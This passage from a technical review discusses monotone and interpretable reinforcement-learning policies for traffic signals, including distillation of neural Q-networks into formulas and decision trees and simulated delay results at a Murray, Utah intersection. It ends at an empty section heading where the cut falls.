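Phase 5, a left turn, loses its green when the queue at phase 2 passes 5 cars and regains it when that queue passes 15, although nothing has changed in the left-turn lane. An engineer could truthfully give the growth of the phase 2 queue as the reason for both the loss and the return of the green. Definition 1 was meant to make such explanations unnecessary.

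Linear scores rule out this return. The difference between two linear scores is a straight line in *s*, which can cross zero only once, so a score that overtakes another stays ahead as the variable keeps rising. Equation 1 lacks this property because a variable can have different exponents in different pairs. If designers gave each variable one exponent for all pairs, the difference between two scores would change in only one direction as that variable rose. This would close the gap without changing the current lights.

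*SymLight* (2025) describes another solution, a traffic policy that scores each traffic movement with a single formula. A signal phase, which in that paper means a whole set of compatible movements, receives the sum of its movements' scores. A movement that belongs to two phases adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out when the policy compares them. The limitation is that a queue can't count for more in one phase than in another.

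Even with shared variables, a longer queue never takes green away from a phase if two conditions hold. The phase's variables must only be able to raise the scores of pairs that include it, without entering any other score, and the policy must always break ties in the same order. Suppose the policy has chosen phases 2 and 5, and the queue at phase 2 grows while everything else stays fixed. The chosen pair's score cannot fall, and the six pairs without phase 2 keep their old scores, which were no higher. The new top pair must therefore include phase 2. In the table above, phase 2 is green in all three rows.

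Equation 1 meets this condition when its weights and exponents are positive. A waiting queue will also get a green light eventually if the competing scores stay below some ceiling, because its total waiting time keeps growing while the cars stand still. The formula sets no limit on how long this takes.

"While everything else stays fixed" is a strong assumption, because a car that joins a queue has not yet waited and so lowers the average waiting time. Suppose a single lane holds three stopped cars that have waited 60 seconds in total, and every weight and exponent is 1, as at the start of training. Leaving aside approaching traffic, the score is 86, the sum of 3 for the cars, 60 for their total wait, 20 for their average wait and 3 for cars per lane. A fourth car changes these contributions to 4, 60, 15 and 4, and the score falls to 83. If the three cars had waited only 6 seconds in total,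 the fourth would have raised the score from 14 to 15.5.

One more stopped car can thus favor green in some states and count against it in others. Equation 1 is monotone in all six of its variables, but not in the sensor measurements they come from. With these weights the dip is brief, because three seconds later the four cars have added 12 seconds of waiting and the score is 98. A large trained weight on average waiting time could make the effect bigger, and dropping that variable would remove it.

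### Switch-type policies

A stricter approach applies the condition to the decision itself. *A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2025) studies controllers that choose one of several queues of data packets at every step. In the scheduling problem, a single server picks a queue to serve, and the number of packets it could process from each queue varies at random. In the routing problem, packets arrive one at a time, and the controller decides which server's queue each one joins.

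A policy is switch-type if it keeps choosing an option that has become more attractive. More exactly, if it picks option *i* in one state, it must also pick *i* in any state where *i*'s own variables are higher and the other options' variables are the same. MaxWeight, a classic scheduling rule that serves the queue with the largest product of length and current capacity, is switch-type. In routing, a long queue is a reason to go elsewhere, so the researchers first negate queue length.

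This condition excludes the policy that favours the shortest queues, which Definition 1 allows. It also excludes the reversal at the intersection, where raising the queue at phase 2 from 10 to 20 cars caused phases 2 and 6 to lose the green. This second exclusion assumes that each phase pair is an option and that the queues at its phases are its variables.

Wigmore and colleagues build the property into a neural network so that it holds whatever values training gives the weights. Each connection uses the exponential of its stored weight, so the effective weight is always positive. Each unit's output rises with its input up to a ceiling and then stays flat, so the network's output can never fall when an input rises. The same network scores each queue using only that queue's variables. During training, the policy picks queues at random, with probabilities that increase with their scores. After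 training, it picks the queue with the highest score. If the chosen queue's variables increase, its score cannot fall and the other queues' scores do not change, so the policy still chooses it.

The argument requires each option to have its own variables. Phase pairs that share a phase don't meet this requirement, so only the weaker guarantee about keeping green at a phase holds for them.

Wigmore and colleagues compared their switch-type network with an ordinary network trained by the same algorithm. They trained a separate policy for each of five scheduling systems with four queues and five routing systems with eight. After a million steps, the two designs performed equally well on the systems they had trained on, but the switch-type network needed less experience to reach that level. The researchers take this as a sign that the best policies for these problems are switch-type. They also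 computed a nearly optimal policy for a system with two queues, and it was switch-type at every queue length they examined, up to 20.

Next they trained one policy of each design jointly on five systems and tested each policy on 95 others. The table gives the average cost as a multiple of the cost under a classic rule, which was MaxWeight for scheduling and joining the shortest queue for routing.

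| Systems | Ordinary network | Switch-type network |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, 5 familiar | 6.90 | 0.860 |
| Scheduling, 95 unseen | 33.7 | 0.870 |
| Routing, 5 familiar | 0.571 | 0.550 |
| Routing, 95 unseen | 1.03 | 0.625 |

The very large numbers come from systems in which the ordinary network let the queues grow without limit. Without results more than five times the classic rule's, the ordinary network's scheduling averages drop to 0.907 on familiar systems and 1.20 on unseen ones. But that leaves out one of the five familiar systems and 19 of the 95 unseen ones, and the switch-type network had no such failures.

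It is uncertain how much of this advantage comes from monotonicity. The ordinary network receives the whole state at once, while the switch-type network applies the same scoring rule to each queue in turn. Sharing one rule across queues could by itself improve performance on new systems, and the experiment did not include a network that shared the rule without being monotone.

Someone also has to choose the direction of every input. In the experiment with many systems, the inputs included each queue's average arrival and service rates, and Wigmore and colleagues chose their signs by training with different combinations of signs on five systems. In scheduling, the best results came from giving a queue lower priority when its average service rate was higher, perhaps because a queue whose link is usually fast can wait until the link is next fast. Few people would have guessed that sign in advance,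 and the constraint would have enforced a wrong guess just as strictly.

Theory can sometimes show that the best decision is monotone. Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2017), in *Computing monotone policies for Markov decision processes*, set out standard conditions for problems in which the states run from worst to best and the actions also have an order. A monotone policy never moves to a lower-numbered action when the state improves. An optimal policy of this kind exists if four conditions hold:

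- Costs do not rise as the state improves.
- A better state now makes a better state more likely at the next step.
- The extra cost of moving up one action does not rise as the state improves.
- The effect of moving up one action on the chance of reaching a good state becomes no less favourable as the state improves.

The example is a machine that is either working or broken, and the controller can replace it or keep using it. Replacement costs the same in both states, while continued use costs nothing if the machine works and something if it is broken. All four conditions hold, so there is an optimal policy with the following property: if it replaces a working machine at a given time, it would also replace a broken one at that time.

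The third condition concerns the difference between two options, and the problem at the intersection is in such a difference. The score of phases 2 and 5 minus that of phases 2 and 6 falls from 0.75 to −0.25, then rises back to 0.75. But the theorem does not readily apply to traffic signals, because phase pairs have no natural order and the state has dozens of variables.

### Monotone networks and the objections to them

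Equation 1 is only one way to build a regulatable score. A neural network can also be monotone, even with far more than 352 parameters. The reversal in the two-unit network came from its weight of −2. If every weight is positive and every unit rises with its input, the output can't fall when an input rises. An engineer then knows the direction of each input's effect but may know little about its size.

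*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to such networks. Its policies decide how many units of a product a retailer should order. When orders take several periods to arrive and unmet demand is lost, the best order quantity falls as stock rises, which is a monotone relation. Theory also shows that it falls by at most one unit for each extra unit in stock or on the way, and that it responds more strongly to recent orders than to older ones. A monotone network would capture the direction of the relation but not these other two properties. This objection applies equally to traffic, where an engineer may care as much about the size of a queue's effect as about its direction.

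Maggiar and colleagues also object to the networks themselves, arguing that the constraints either limit what a network can represent or make it hard to train, and that monotone networks do not work well in practice. They did not train a monotone network for comparison, but earlier theory supports part of their argument.

Positive weights work poorly with relu units, the most common kind, because the resulting network can represent only convex functions, whose slopes never decrease. Each unit's slope rises from 0 to 1 and never falls, and adding units with positive weights preserves this property. The network therefore can't express diminishing returns, such as a fortieth waiting car that matters less than the second. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, use the square root as an example. However large such a network is, its error in approximating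 √*x* is at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. The straight line *x* + 1/8 does as well as any convex function can. Equation 1 can reproduce the square root exactly, with an exponent of 0.5.

Units with a ceiling avoid the problem, so Wigmore and colleagues use them. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that a four-layer network of threshold units can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range as closely as desired. A threshold unit outputs 1 when its weighted input reaches a set level and 0 otherwise.

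Two layers are not enough. Suppose the score should be 1 when two streets have one car each, and 0 when either street has two cars and the other has none. Any unit that switches on in the first case must also switch on when both cars are on the street it weights more heavily. The scores in the two cases that should score 0 therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

Ruling out negative weights can also make a network much larger, even when the function it approximates never falls. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function that ordinary threshold networks can approximate with a moderate number of units, while the number that monotone networks need grows exponentially with a power of the number of inputs. Their function comes from graph theory and may not resemble a useful traffic score.

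Training is the remaining difficulty. If many units start at their ceiling, small changes in the weights leave their output unchanged, and learning slows. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) replaces these units with alternating layers of relu units and mirror-image units, which rise up to zero and are flat beyond it. A mirror-image unit can represent diminishing returns, and four alternating layers can fit any monotone set of data points. The paper also presents a version that chooses the kind of unit by the sign of each weight, so the weights need no constraint. This version trained more stably and compared well with older monotone designs. The work answers much of the complaint about expressiveness and some of the complaint about training, though it was tested on prediction tasks rather than control.

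The design of Wigmore and colleagues still has one weakness of ceilings. A network of such units has a maximum score, so two queues that have both reached it will tie even if one is ten times as long as the other. This does not seem to have affected any of their test systems.

Maggiar and colleagues prefer a penalty during training. They subtract from the reward a multiple of the squared amount by which the policy breaks each rule, for example by ordering more when stock is higher. This method can handle the limits on size as well as direction and needs no special network, but it checks the rules only in states the policy visits in training. Sartor and colleagues call this soft monotonicity, in contrast to the hard kind that the network's structure guarantees.

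In a stable simulated market, the penalty changed the average reward by between −0.26 and +0.07 per cent. It mattered more with sales data from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. The researchers trained policies on 26 weeks of sales and tested them on about three years that included Christmas peaks and the 2016 earthquake, repeating the training on 200 random samples of products. With 1,000 products in each sample, the median reward was 2,200 with the penalty and 2,198 without it. But the mean reward without the penalty was about −735,000, because a few policies failed disastrously.

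In one failed run, demand after the earthquake pushed the policy into stock levels it had never met in training. The policy ordered more although its stock was already very high, which raised the stock further and led to still larger orders. Within the usual range, the policies with and without the penalty were very similar. The paper reports the same figure, 2,198.36, for the mean of the penalised policies and the median of the unpenalised ones. These two values also match at other sample sizes, so one row is probably a copying error. Still, the paper's histogram of rewards shows that the unpenalised policies had more very bad results.

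This experiment also supports hard constraints. The damage occurred in states outside the training data, where a penalty might keep a network monotone but cannot guarantee it. A network built to be monotone could not have ordered more because its stock was higher, even at levels nobody had anticipated.

Designers can now guarantee monotonicity in several ways. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) lists networks that integrate a positive function, networks that limit how steep the output can be, and networks that are trained without constraints and then proved monotone by computer. It notes that they all use a single snapshot of inputs and do not model how the effect of an earlier input fades over time. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) takes the minimum of several maxima of positively weighted sums, and proves that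 the result is monotone and can approximate a broad class of monotone functions.

Most of these networks remain hard to read. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, address this with a network that has an adjustable curve on each connection instead of a single weight. Every curve rises whatever its parameter values, and a person can plot each one. The design was competitive with the best monotone networks on a standard set of prediction tasks. An engineer could use the curves to see where a longer queue starts to matter less, although in a network with several layers she would still have to trace the queue's effect through many curves.

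## Training a constrained substitute from a neural network

To use Equation 1 at the Murray intersection, an engineer has to find good values for its 352 parameters. Ault and colleagues found that Q-learning, the obvious method, could not reach a reasonable policy with the formula in place of the neural network, even in artificially light traffic.

Q-learning computes its targets from its own current estimates. Early in training, these estimates cover only the next few seconds of reward, and later they extend to half a minute or more. A network with thousands of weights can fit the function needed at each stage, but Ault and colleagues concluded that their formula could not. An error in the estimate for one state then enters the targets for the states that lead to it.

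A policy can choose the best action without accurate values. Suppose two streets have queues of *x* and *y* cars. A green light is worth *x* − (*x* + *y*)²/10 on the first street and *y* − (*x* + *y*)²/10 on the second, where the squared term is a penalty for heavy traffic that applies whichever street gets the green. The value of a green on the first street rises with *x* while the queues total fewer than 5 cars and falls after that, so no regulatable function can equal it. But the best choice is always the street with the longer queue, which can be found by scoring the streets *x* and *y* and picking the higher score.

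### A network that learns and a formula that acts

Ault and colleagues therefore train a network and a regulatable function side by side. Every three seconds, the program goes through these steps:

1. It gives green to the phase pair with the highest score under the formula. With a probability of 5 per cent, it picks a random pair instead.
2. It stores the outcome, as in ordinary deep Q-learning, in a memory that holds 100,000 steps.
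3. It draws 32 stored steps at random and uses them to update the network.
4. It draws more random batches and adjusts the formula's parameters to bring its choices closer to the network's.

The network, which has three hidden layers of 64 units, never controls the lights. It can still learn from steps that another policy generated because Q-learning is off-policy. The target uses the best action in the next state, whether or not the controller takes it.

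Distillation trains a simple model, the student, to copy a complex one, the teacher. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) distinguishes offline distillation, in which the teacher has finished training, from online distillation, in which teacher and student learn together. Ault and colleagues use the online form, but their student chooses the actions. They object that earlier methods had to train a network fully before extracting a readable policy, so an unreadable policy would be in control throughout training. The objection is strongest for a controller that learns on a real street. An agency with a good simulator could train the network in simulation and deploy only the student.

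The acting policy keeps its readable form throughout training, but its parameters can change every three seconds. To explain a decision, an engineer would need a record of the parameters in use when it was made. About once a minute the policy chooses at random, and traffic conditions cannot explain those choices. Ault and colleagues stopped the random choices after 20 simulated days.

### Matching values, proportions or choices

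The fourth step needs a loss, a number that measures how far the formula is from the network and that training is meant to reduce. Ault and colleagues compared three losses. Below, *Q* stands for the network's values and *G* for the formula's scores.

Deep Regulatable Q-learning (DRQ) is designed to match values. For each stored step, its loss is (*y* − *G*(*s*, *a*))², where *a* is the action the controller took and *y* is the network's training target for that step.

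Deep Regulatable Softmax Q-learning (DRSQ) trains the formula to match the network's values after the softmax function has converted both to proportions. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ *X*(*a*) log *Z*(*a*), summed over all actions, where *X* is the softmax of the network's values and *Z* is the softmax of the formula's scores.

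Deep Regulatable Hardmax Q-learning (DRHQ) trains the substitute to match only the network's choice of action. It uses the same loss but sets *X* to 1 for the network's best action and 0 for every other, so the loss reduces to −log *Z*(best action).

Here is a state with three possible actions.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's value | 10 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Softmax of the values | 0.622 | 0.377 | 0.0002 |
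| Formula's score | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Softmax of the scores | 0.821 | 0.111 | 0.067 |

The controller and the network both choose A, so the policy doesn't need to change in this state. If the controller took A and the target was 10, the DRQ loss is still (10 − 3)² = 49. The DRSQ loss is about 0.95, and it would be about 0.66 even if the controller matched the network's proportions perfectly, because those proportions are split between A and B. The DRHQ loss is about 0.20 and can fall towards 0.

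To satisfy DRQ, the scores would have to become 10, 9.5 and 2. DRSQ requires only that A lead B by 0.5 and C by 8, so scores of 8, 7.5 and 0 would do. In other words, the scores must equal the values up to an added constant, which may differ from state to state. The paper wrongly describes this as proportionality. Doubling the values to 20, 19 and 4 keeps them in proportion but changes the softmax shares of A and B from 62 and 38 per cent to 73 and 27.

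DRHQ only requires A to have the highest score. A larger lead still reduces the loss a little, so training continues to adjust the formula, but weakly, on states where it already chooses correctly. Here the slope of the loss with respect to A's score is −0.18. If the scores of A and B were swapped, the formula would choose wrongly and the slope would be −0.89, about five times as steep.

Matching choices takes less capacity than matching values because it constrains the scores less. With eleven phase pairs, matching values fixes eleven numbers in every state, and matching proportions fixes ten differences between scores. Matching choices only requires one score to exceed the other ten, which many sets of scores do. In the experiments, DRQ performed significantly worse than the other two methods. DRHQ had a small but significant advantage over DRSQ in light traffic and performed about as well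 in medium and heavy traffic.

Matching values can also work poorly when the student has as much capacity as the teacher. *Policy Distillation* (2015) compared similar losses on four Atari games, using students with exactly the same design as their teachers. The students trained with squared error performed worst, even though training made that error small. The paper attributes this to the fact that the best action can depend on a tiny difference between values, which barely affects the squared error. In the state above, a student with scores of 9.7, 9.8 and 2 has a total squared error of only 0.18 but chooses B, while a student with scores of 3, 1 and 0.5 has a total of 123.5 but chooses A.

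In the Atari experiments, a softmax loss worked better than one that used only the best action, apparently the reverse of the traffic result. But the values were divided by 0.01 before the softmax was applied. This turns the gap of 0.5 between A and B into a gap of 50 and gives A nearly all the probability, so in this state the loss is almost the same as DRHQ's.

DRHQ is simple, but it ignores how bad a mistake is. Scores of 1, 3 and 0.5 would make the formula choose B, and scores of 1, 0.5 and 3 would make it choose C, but the loss would be 2.20 in both cases. By the network's estimates, B is worse than the best action by 0.5 and C by 8. DRSQ partly reflects this difference, with losses of 1.44 and 2.39. DRHQ also treats all states alike, so a near-tie between two almost empty streets counts as much as a state in which the wrong light would block the junction. Near-ties may also be far more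 common, so a small formula could use most of its capacity on them.

### Weighting states by what is at stake

The simplest way to copy a trained teacher is behaviour cloning, which records the states the teacher visits and the actions it takes there, then fits the student to that record. Its weakness is that a mistake can take the student to a state the teacher would never have reached, for which the record contains no action. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross and others published in 2011, corrects this. It runs the student, gets the teacher's action for each state the student visited, adds these actions to the data, refits the student and repeats. The method of Ault and colleagues has the same advantage, because the formula chooses the actions and the stored states are therefore the ones it reaches.

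Kohler and colleagues compared these methods in a study that produced about 40,000 distilled policies, including linear formulas, trees and small networks. DAgger gave better students than behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

DAgger still counts every disagreement equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed a version called Q-DAgger that takes account of the teacher's values. They start from the exact cost of a student's action,

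ℓ(*s*, π) = *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)),

where *V*(*s*) is what the teacher expects to earn from state *s* and *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) is what it would earn if the student π chose one action and the teacher took over again. They prove that the sum of these costs along the student's own path equals, on average, the difference between the two policies' total rewards.

This loss is hard to minimise directly, so Q-DAgger minimises an upper bound on it. It weights each disagreement by the gap in value between the best and worst actions in that state, *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*). The weight is close to zero where all actions are about equally good.

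For a task of *T* steps, the performance bound guarantees that at least one student's total reward is no less than the teacher's minus *T*ε, apart from a term that grows very slowly. This holds with high probability, given enough rounds of training. Here ε is the lowest average weighted loss that any policy of the student's form could achieve on the states visited in training. The corresponding bound for DAgger has *uT*ε in place of *T*ε, where ε measures unweighted disagreement with the teacher and *u* is the largest drop in total reward that a single wrong action can cause.

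Suppose the task is to balance a pole for 200 steps, with a reward of 1 per step. One wrong push can lose all the reward that would have followed, so *u* can be close to 200. If the student disagrees with the teacher in 1 per cent of states, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, which is twice the reward available and therefore guarantees nothing. Q-DAgger's bound allows a loss of only 200 × 0.01 = 2 if all those disagreements fall in states with a weight of 1, but 400 if they all fall in states with a weight of 200. Q-DAgger's bound is therefore tighter only when the student is accurate in the critical states.

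Bastani and colleagues give an example in which choosing the student that agrees with the teacher most often selects the worse policy. In one version, 19 positions lie in a row, numbered from −9 to 9, and the agent starts at 0. Stepping down at −8 earns 30, reaching 9 earns 29.5, and nothing else earns anything. The teacher walks left to −8 and steps down. One student always goes left, so it matches the teacher until −8 but never steps down and earns nothing. The other always goes right and earns 29.5.

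The student that goes left agrees with the teacher at nine of its ten positions, but it walks past −8 without stepping down and earns nothing. The student that goes right agrees at only one of its ten positions but earns 29.5. Ranking the students by plain agreement therefore puts the worse one first. The exact cost, averaged over the 30 steps of the task, ranks them correctly, at 1 for going left and about 0.017 for going right.

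However, Q-DAgger does not train on the exact cost, and its weights do not fix this example. An unavailable action ends the run with no reward, so at every position from −8 to 8 the worst action is worth 0 and the best is worth 30. These positions therefore all have the same weight, and minimizing the weighted loss, like maximizing plain agreement, selects the student that always goes left. The paper's proof concerns the exact cost, so it does not show that the training method would choose a good student here.

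The weight measures how bad a mistake could be, which may differ greatly from how bad the student's mistake is. In the state with values of 10, 9.5 and 2, every disagreement has a weight of 8, including the choice of B, which is only 0.5 below the best value. An intersection with eleven phase pairs will often have at least one terrible choice, such as giving green to empty lanes while long queues wait, so the weight could be high even when the two best pairs are nearly tied.

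A method that weighted each wrong action by the reward it loses would avoid this, and in small problems these losses can be calculated exactly. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, studied a simulated task with 16,944 reachable states in which an agent has to find a key and open a door. A standard worst-case formula limits the student's loss to 2*R*ε/(1 − γ)², where *R* is the largest possible reward for one step and ε is the rate of disagreement. With γ at 0.99, a disagreement rate of 1 per cent gives a limit of 200*R*, which is the largest possible difference between any two policies. Garrido-Merchán instead added up how much more the teacher's action would gain than the student's in each state where they disagreed, weighted by how often the teacher visits that state. The resulting limit was typically about 13,700 times tighter and was informative in all fifteen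 runs. But this method requires a complete model of the task and a list of every state, and nobody has these for a busy intersection.

### VIPER and the size of the tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted their students to be decision trees because a computer can check trees efficiently, and they went on to prove properties of several. The usual algorithm for building a tree, CART, chooses one yes-or-no question at a time and does not meet the conditions of the Q-DAgger theorem. They therefore adapted the method and called the result VIPER. Each round has four steps:

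1. Run the current student (or the teacher, in the first round) and record the teacher's action in every state visited.
2. Add these examples to all the earlier ones.
3. Draw a new sample from the collection, in which a state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
4. Build a tree from the sample with CART.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in a separate test. The performance bound does not formally cover these trees.

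On the Atari game Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds of ten games each. The teacher was a deep Q-network with a perfect score of 21, and the trees received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to match the perfect score, while DAgger needed one with 7,967. A score of 20 required 127 nodes with VIPER and 3,459 with DAgger. Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason for the smaller trees is that VIPER concentrates on critical states. Pong suits this approach because the paddle's movement often matters little while the ball is far away.

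Later experiments with small trees found that VIPER had much less advantage over DAgger. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) limited the trees to a depth of five or eight questions. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum reward of 500, VIPER scored 457 at depth five and 480 at depth eight, compared with 446 and 476 for a version of DAgger. On a simulated moon lander, VIPER did slightly worse than DAgger at both depths. Marton and colleagues cite the same finding from Kohler and colleagues' *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For Atari games, however, Kohler and colleagues got their best students from Q-DAgger, using a version of the games that lists the objects on the screen.

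The weighting therefore seems to help on some tasks and make little difference on others. It requires a teacher with Q-values and a limited set of actions. A signal controller trained by deep Q-learning has both, so multiplying DRHQ's loss by a weight would be a small change. Ault and colleagues did not test this change.

### Training without a teacher

A student can also learn directly from reward. Ault and colleagues tried two ways with Equation 1. One, covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), draws sets of parameters at random around a central guess, tests each in the simulator, moves the guess towards the best sets and adjusts how widely it searches. It never estimates the value of an action, so the formula only has to choose good actions. It can also minimise the delay that the simulator measures as vehicles leave, while the other methods rely on waiting times observed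 before then.

Each update of the central guess required 24 simulated days of traffic. In medium traffic, CMA-ES needed at least 600 days to match a conventional controller and nearly 4,000 more, or eleven years, to become stable. It also tried extreme settings, some of which failed to clear the traffic by the end of the day. These problems rule it out for learning on a real street. Learning in a simulator takes a lot of computation but is possible, because many computers can test different settings at the same time.

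CMA-ES eventually outperformed DRHQ, so Equation 1 can represent better policies than imitation found. But two simpler formulas, one based on polynomials and the other on Fourier series, still failed to clear the traffic after more than 100 rounds of search.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Ault and colleagues used it to adjust the formula directly, with a neural network only estimating how good each state was. Learning was smooth but slow. PPO took about 15 simulated days to match the conventional controller in light and medium traffic and never matched it in heavy traffic. DRSQ and DRHQ beat that controller after one day in light and medium traffic and after 20 days in heavy traffic. Training the formula to copy a neural network made learning faster, even though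 the formula could not copy the network fully.

Trees are harder to train in this way because their questions have yes-or-no answers. A slight change to a threshold usually leaves every action the same, so there is no slope to follow. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) instead wrote the whole problem as a set of linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1, and gave it to a commercial solver. The solver looks for the tree of a given size with the highest expected reward, and it can sometimes prove that no better tree of that size exists.

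They compared their trees with VIPER's on 13 small problems, limiting the trees to three tests per decision. VIPER learned from an optimal policy. Below are some of the results after up to two hours, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible.

| Problem | VIPER | Direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a slippery lake, 12 by 12 squares | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger hunting an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
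| Simple traffic intersection | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Direct optimisation did at least as well on 11 of the 13 tasks. It did clearly worse only on noughts and crosses, which has 2,424 states and was too large for the solver to finish.

The lake example shows how imitation can fail. The perfect policy often visits the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used part of its small tree for that side. But the tree was too simple to follow the whole route, so it rarely reached the right-hand side and fell into holes on the left. The directly optimised tree took a different, simpler route, much like the student that always goes right and earns 29.5. A student too small to copy its teacher may need a different plan, which imitation does not train it to find.

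The solver needs a full list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Vos and Verwer later removed this requirement in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by training trees from simulated experience. These trees were competitive with distilled ones, but the method can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves.

Marton and colleagues also train trees directly, with PPO. Their method, SYMPOL, uses hard yes-or-no questions when the tree acts, but treats the answers as if they changed smoothly when it computes how to adjust the tree. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with about 60 for distilled trees limited to five questions per decision and 292 for those limited to eight. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

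| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, 5 questions | Distilled, 8 questions | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a double pendulum | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Landing on the moon | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Driving out of a valley | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

SYMPOL performs far better on two tasks and about as well as the larger distilled trees on two others. Each figure comes from only five training runs. On the moon lander task, no tree performed nearly as well as the neural network.

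Marton and colleagues attribute the advantage to "information loss", the drop in reward when a tree replaces the trained network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats this argument. A directly trained tree has almost no information loss by this measure because it is compared with itself. The SYMPOL moon lander had little information loss and still performed badly. The reward of the final tree is what matters for deployment, and a larger tree can make up for some of the loss. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* allowed distilled trees up to 1,024 leaves, and on the moon lander the tree scored 233 while its teacher scored 149.

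Results from robotics and driving are also mixed. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues compared directly trained trees with DAgger trees on six tasks. When each leaf held a fixed action, each method had the higher average on three tasks. When each leaf could hold a small linear formula, direct training did better on five tasks, but those trees could also represent more.

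*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) presents a distillation method that grows a tree step by step instead of fitting a full one at once. With enough nodes, these trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size.

Two papers from 2026 combine the approaches by distilling a policy first and then editing it according to reward. The pruning paper removes the parts of a tree that the policy uses least, runs the smaller tree and undoes the cut if the reward falls too far. The check is necessary because some rarely used parts turned out to be crucial, as expected if critical states are rare. Garrido-Merchán distils a policy into a list of logical rules and keeps an edit only if an exact calculation shows that it raises the reward. On the key-and-door task, the edited rules were optimal in every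 run, and in fifteen runs out of fifteen they beat teachers whose training had been cut short. On pole balancing, where the states are continuous, the rules did worse than ordinary distilled trees in all fifteen runs.

Direct optimisation thus has the better record for very small trees on small problems, but no result so far shows that it beats distillation in general. For Equation 1, DRHQ learns within days, while CMA-ES finds better parameters but needs years of simulated traffic. An engineer could start CMA-ES from the parameters that DRHQ found, although Ault and colleagues did not try this. They planned instead to speed up early training by having the formula learn from a controller already in use.

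## How much performance a constrained policy gives up

Ault and colleagues report that Equation 1 cut delay at the Murray intersection by up to 30 per cent, compared with an ordinary signal controller, when it used parameters that CMA-ES found offline. With those parameters it also kept pace with a neural network. The saving over an ordinary controller was up to 19.4 per cent with DRHQ, which learned while it controlled the lights and did worse than the network.

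### Three days of traffic in Murray

Utah's transportation department publishes vehicle counts for 2,092 signalised intersections, broken down by entry road, exit road and five-minute interval. Ault and colleagues fed the counts for the intersection of State Street and East 4500 South into the traffic simulator SUMO, which released vehicles at random within each interval. They simulated three days in 2019, each from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m.

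| Day | Traffic | Vehicles | Vehicles per minute, off-peak | Vehicles per minute, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 May | Light | 45,112 | 35 | 77 |
| Wednesday 1 May | Medium | 51,298 | 46 | 85 |
| Friday 21 June | Heavy | 61,261 | 59 | 95 |

The paper's average arrival rates fit twelve hours of traffic, not fourteen, so one of its figures is probably wrong. This should not affect the comparison between controllers, which all faced the same demand.

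The baseline was an actuated controller, a common type. It runs through the phases in a fixed order, with left turns before through traffic, and extends a green light while vehicles keep arriving. Ault and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network as the unconstrained comparison. They ran 30 trials with different random seeds and measured average delay per vehicle.

| Source of the formula's parameters | Delay against the actuated controller | Delay against the network | Simulated days needed to match the actuated controller |
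|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Up to 30% lower | Competitive on all three days | At least 600 in medium traffic |
| DRHQ | Up to 19.4% lower | Higher | 1 in light and medium traffic, 20 in heavy |
| PPO | Worse in heavy traffic | Higher | About 15 in light and medium traffic, never in heavy |

At its best, the formula produced about 42 seconds of delay with CMA-ES and 48 seconds with DRHQ for every minute of delay under the actuated controller. These two results may come from different days, so the difference between them may not match the gap on any one day.

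The two results are easy to confuse. In their abstract and on the web page for their code, Ault and colleagues say the formula is as effective as a deep neural network, and soon afterwards they give the figure of 19.4 per cent. But the claim of equal performance is based on CMA-ES, which needs years of traffic, so an agency could get that performance only with a good simulator.

The comparison with the network also favours CMA-ES, which minimised the delay itself rather than observed waiting times and used roughly a hundred times as much traffic as the network did. A network with the same advantages might have done better. "Competitive" therefore means that the formula can match one strong learned controller. It may still fall some way short of the best possible policy, which Ault and colleagues considered infeasible to compute.

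The results are also limited because they come from a single simulated intersection. The learning curves measure each policy on the same day's demand that it was training on, with new random arrivals, so they do not show how parameters tuned for a Friday in June would perform during a lane closure in November. The actuated controller's maximum green of 300 seconds is long, and a shorter limit might have made that controller harder to beat.

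### Values, choices and searches

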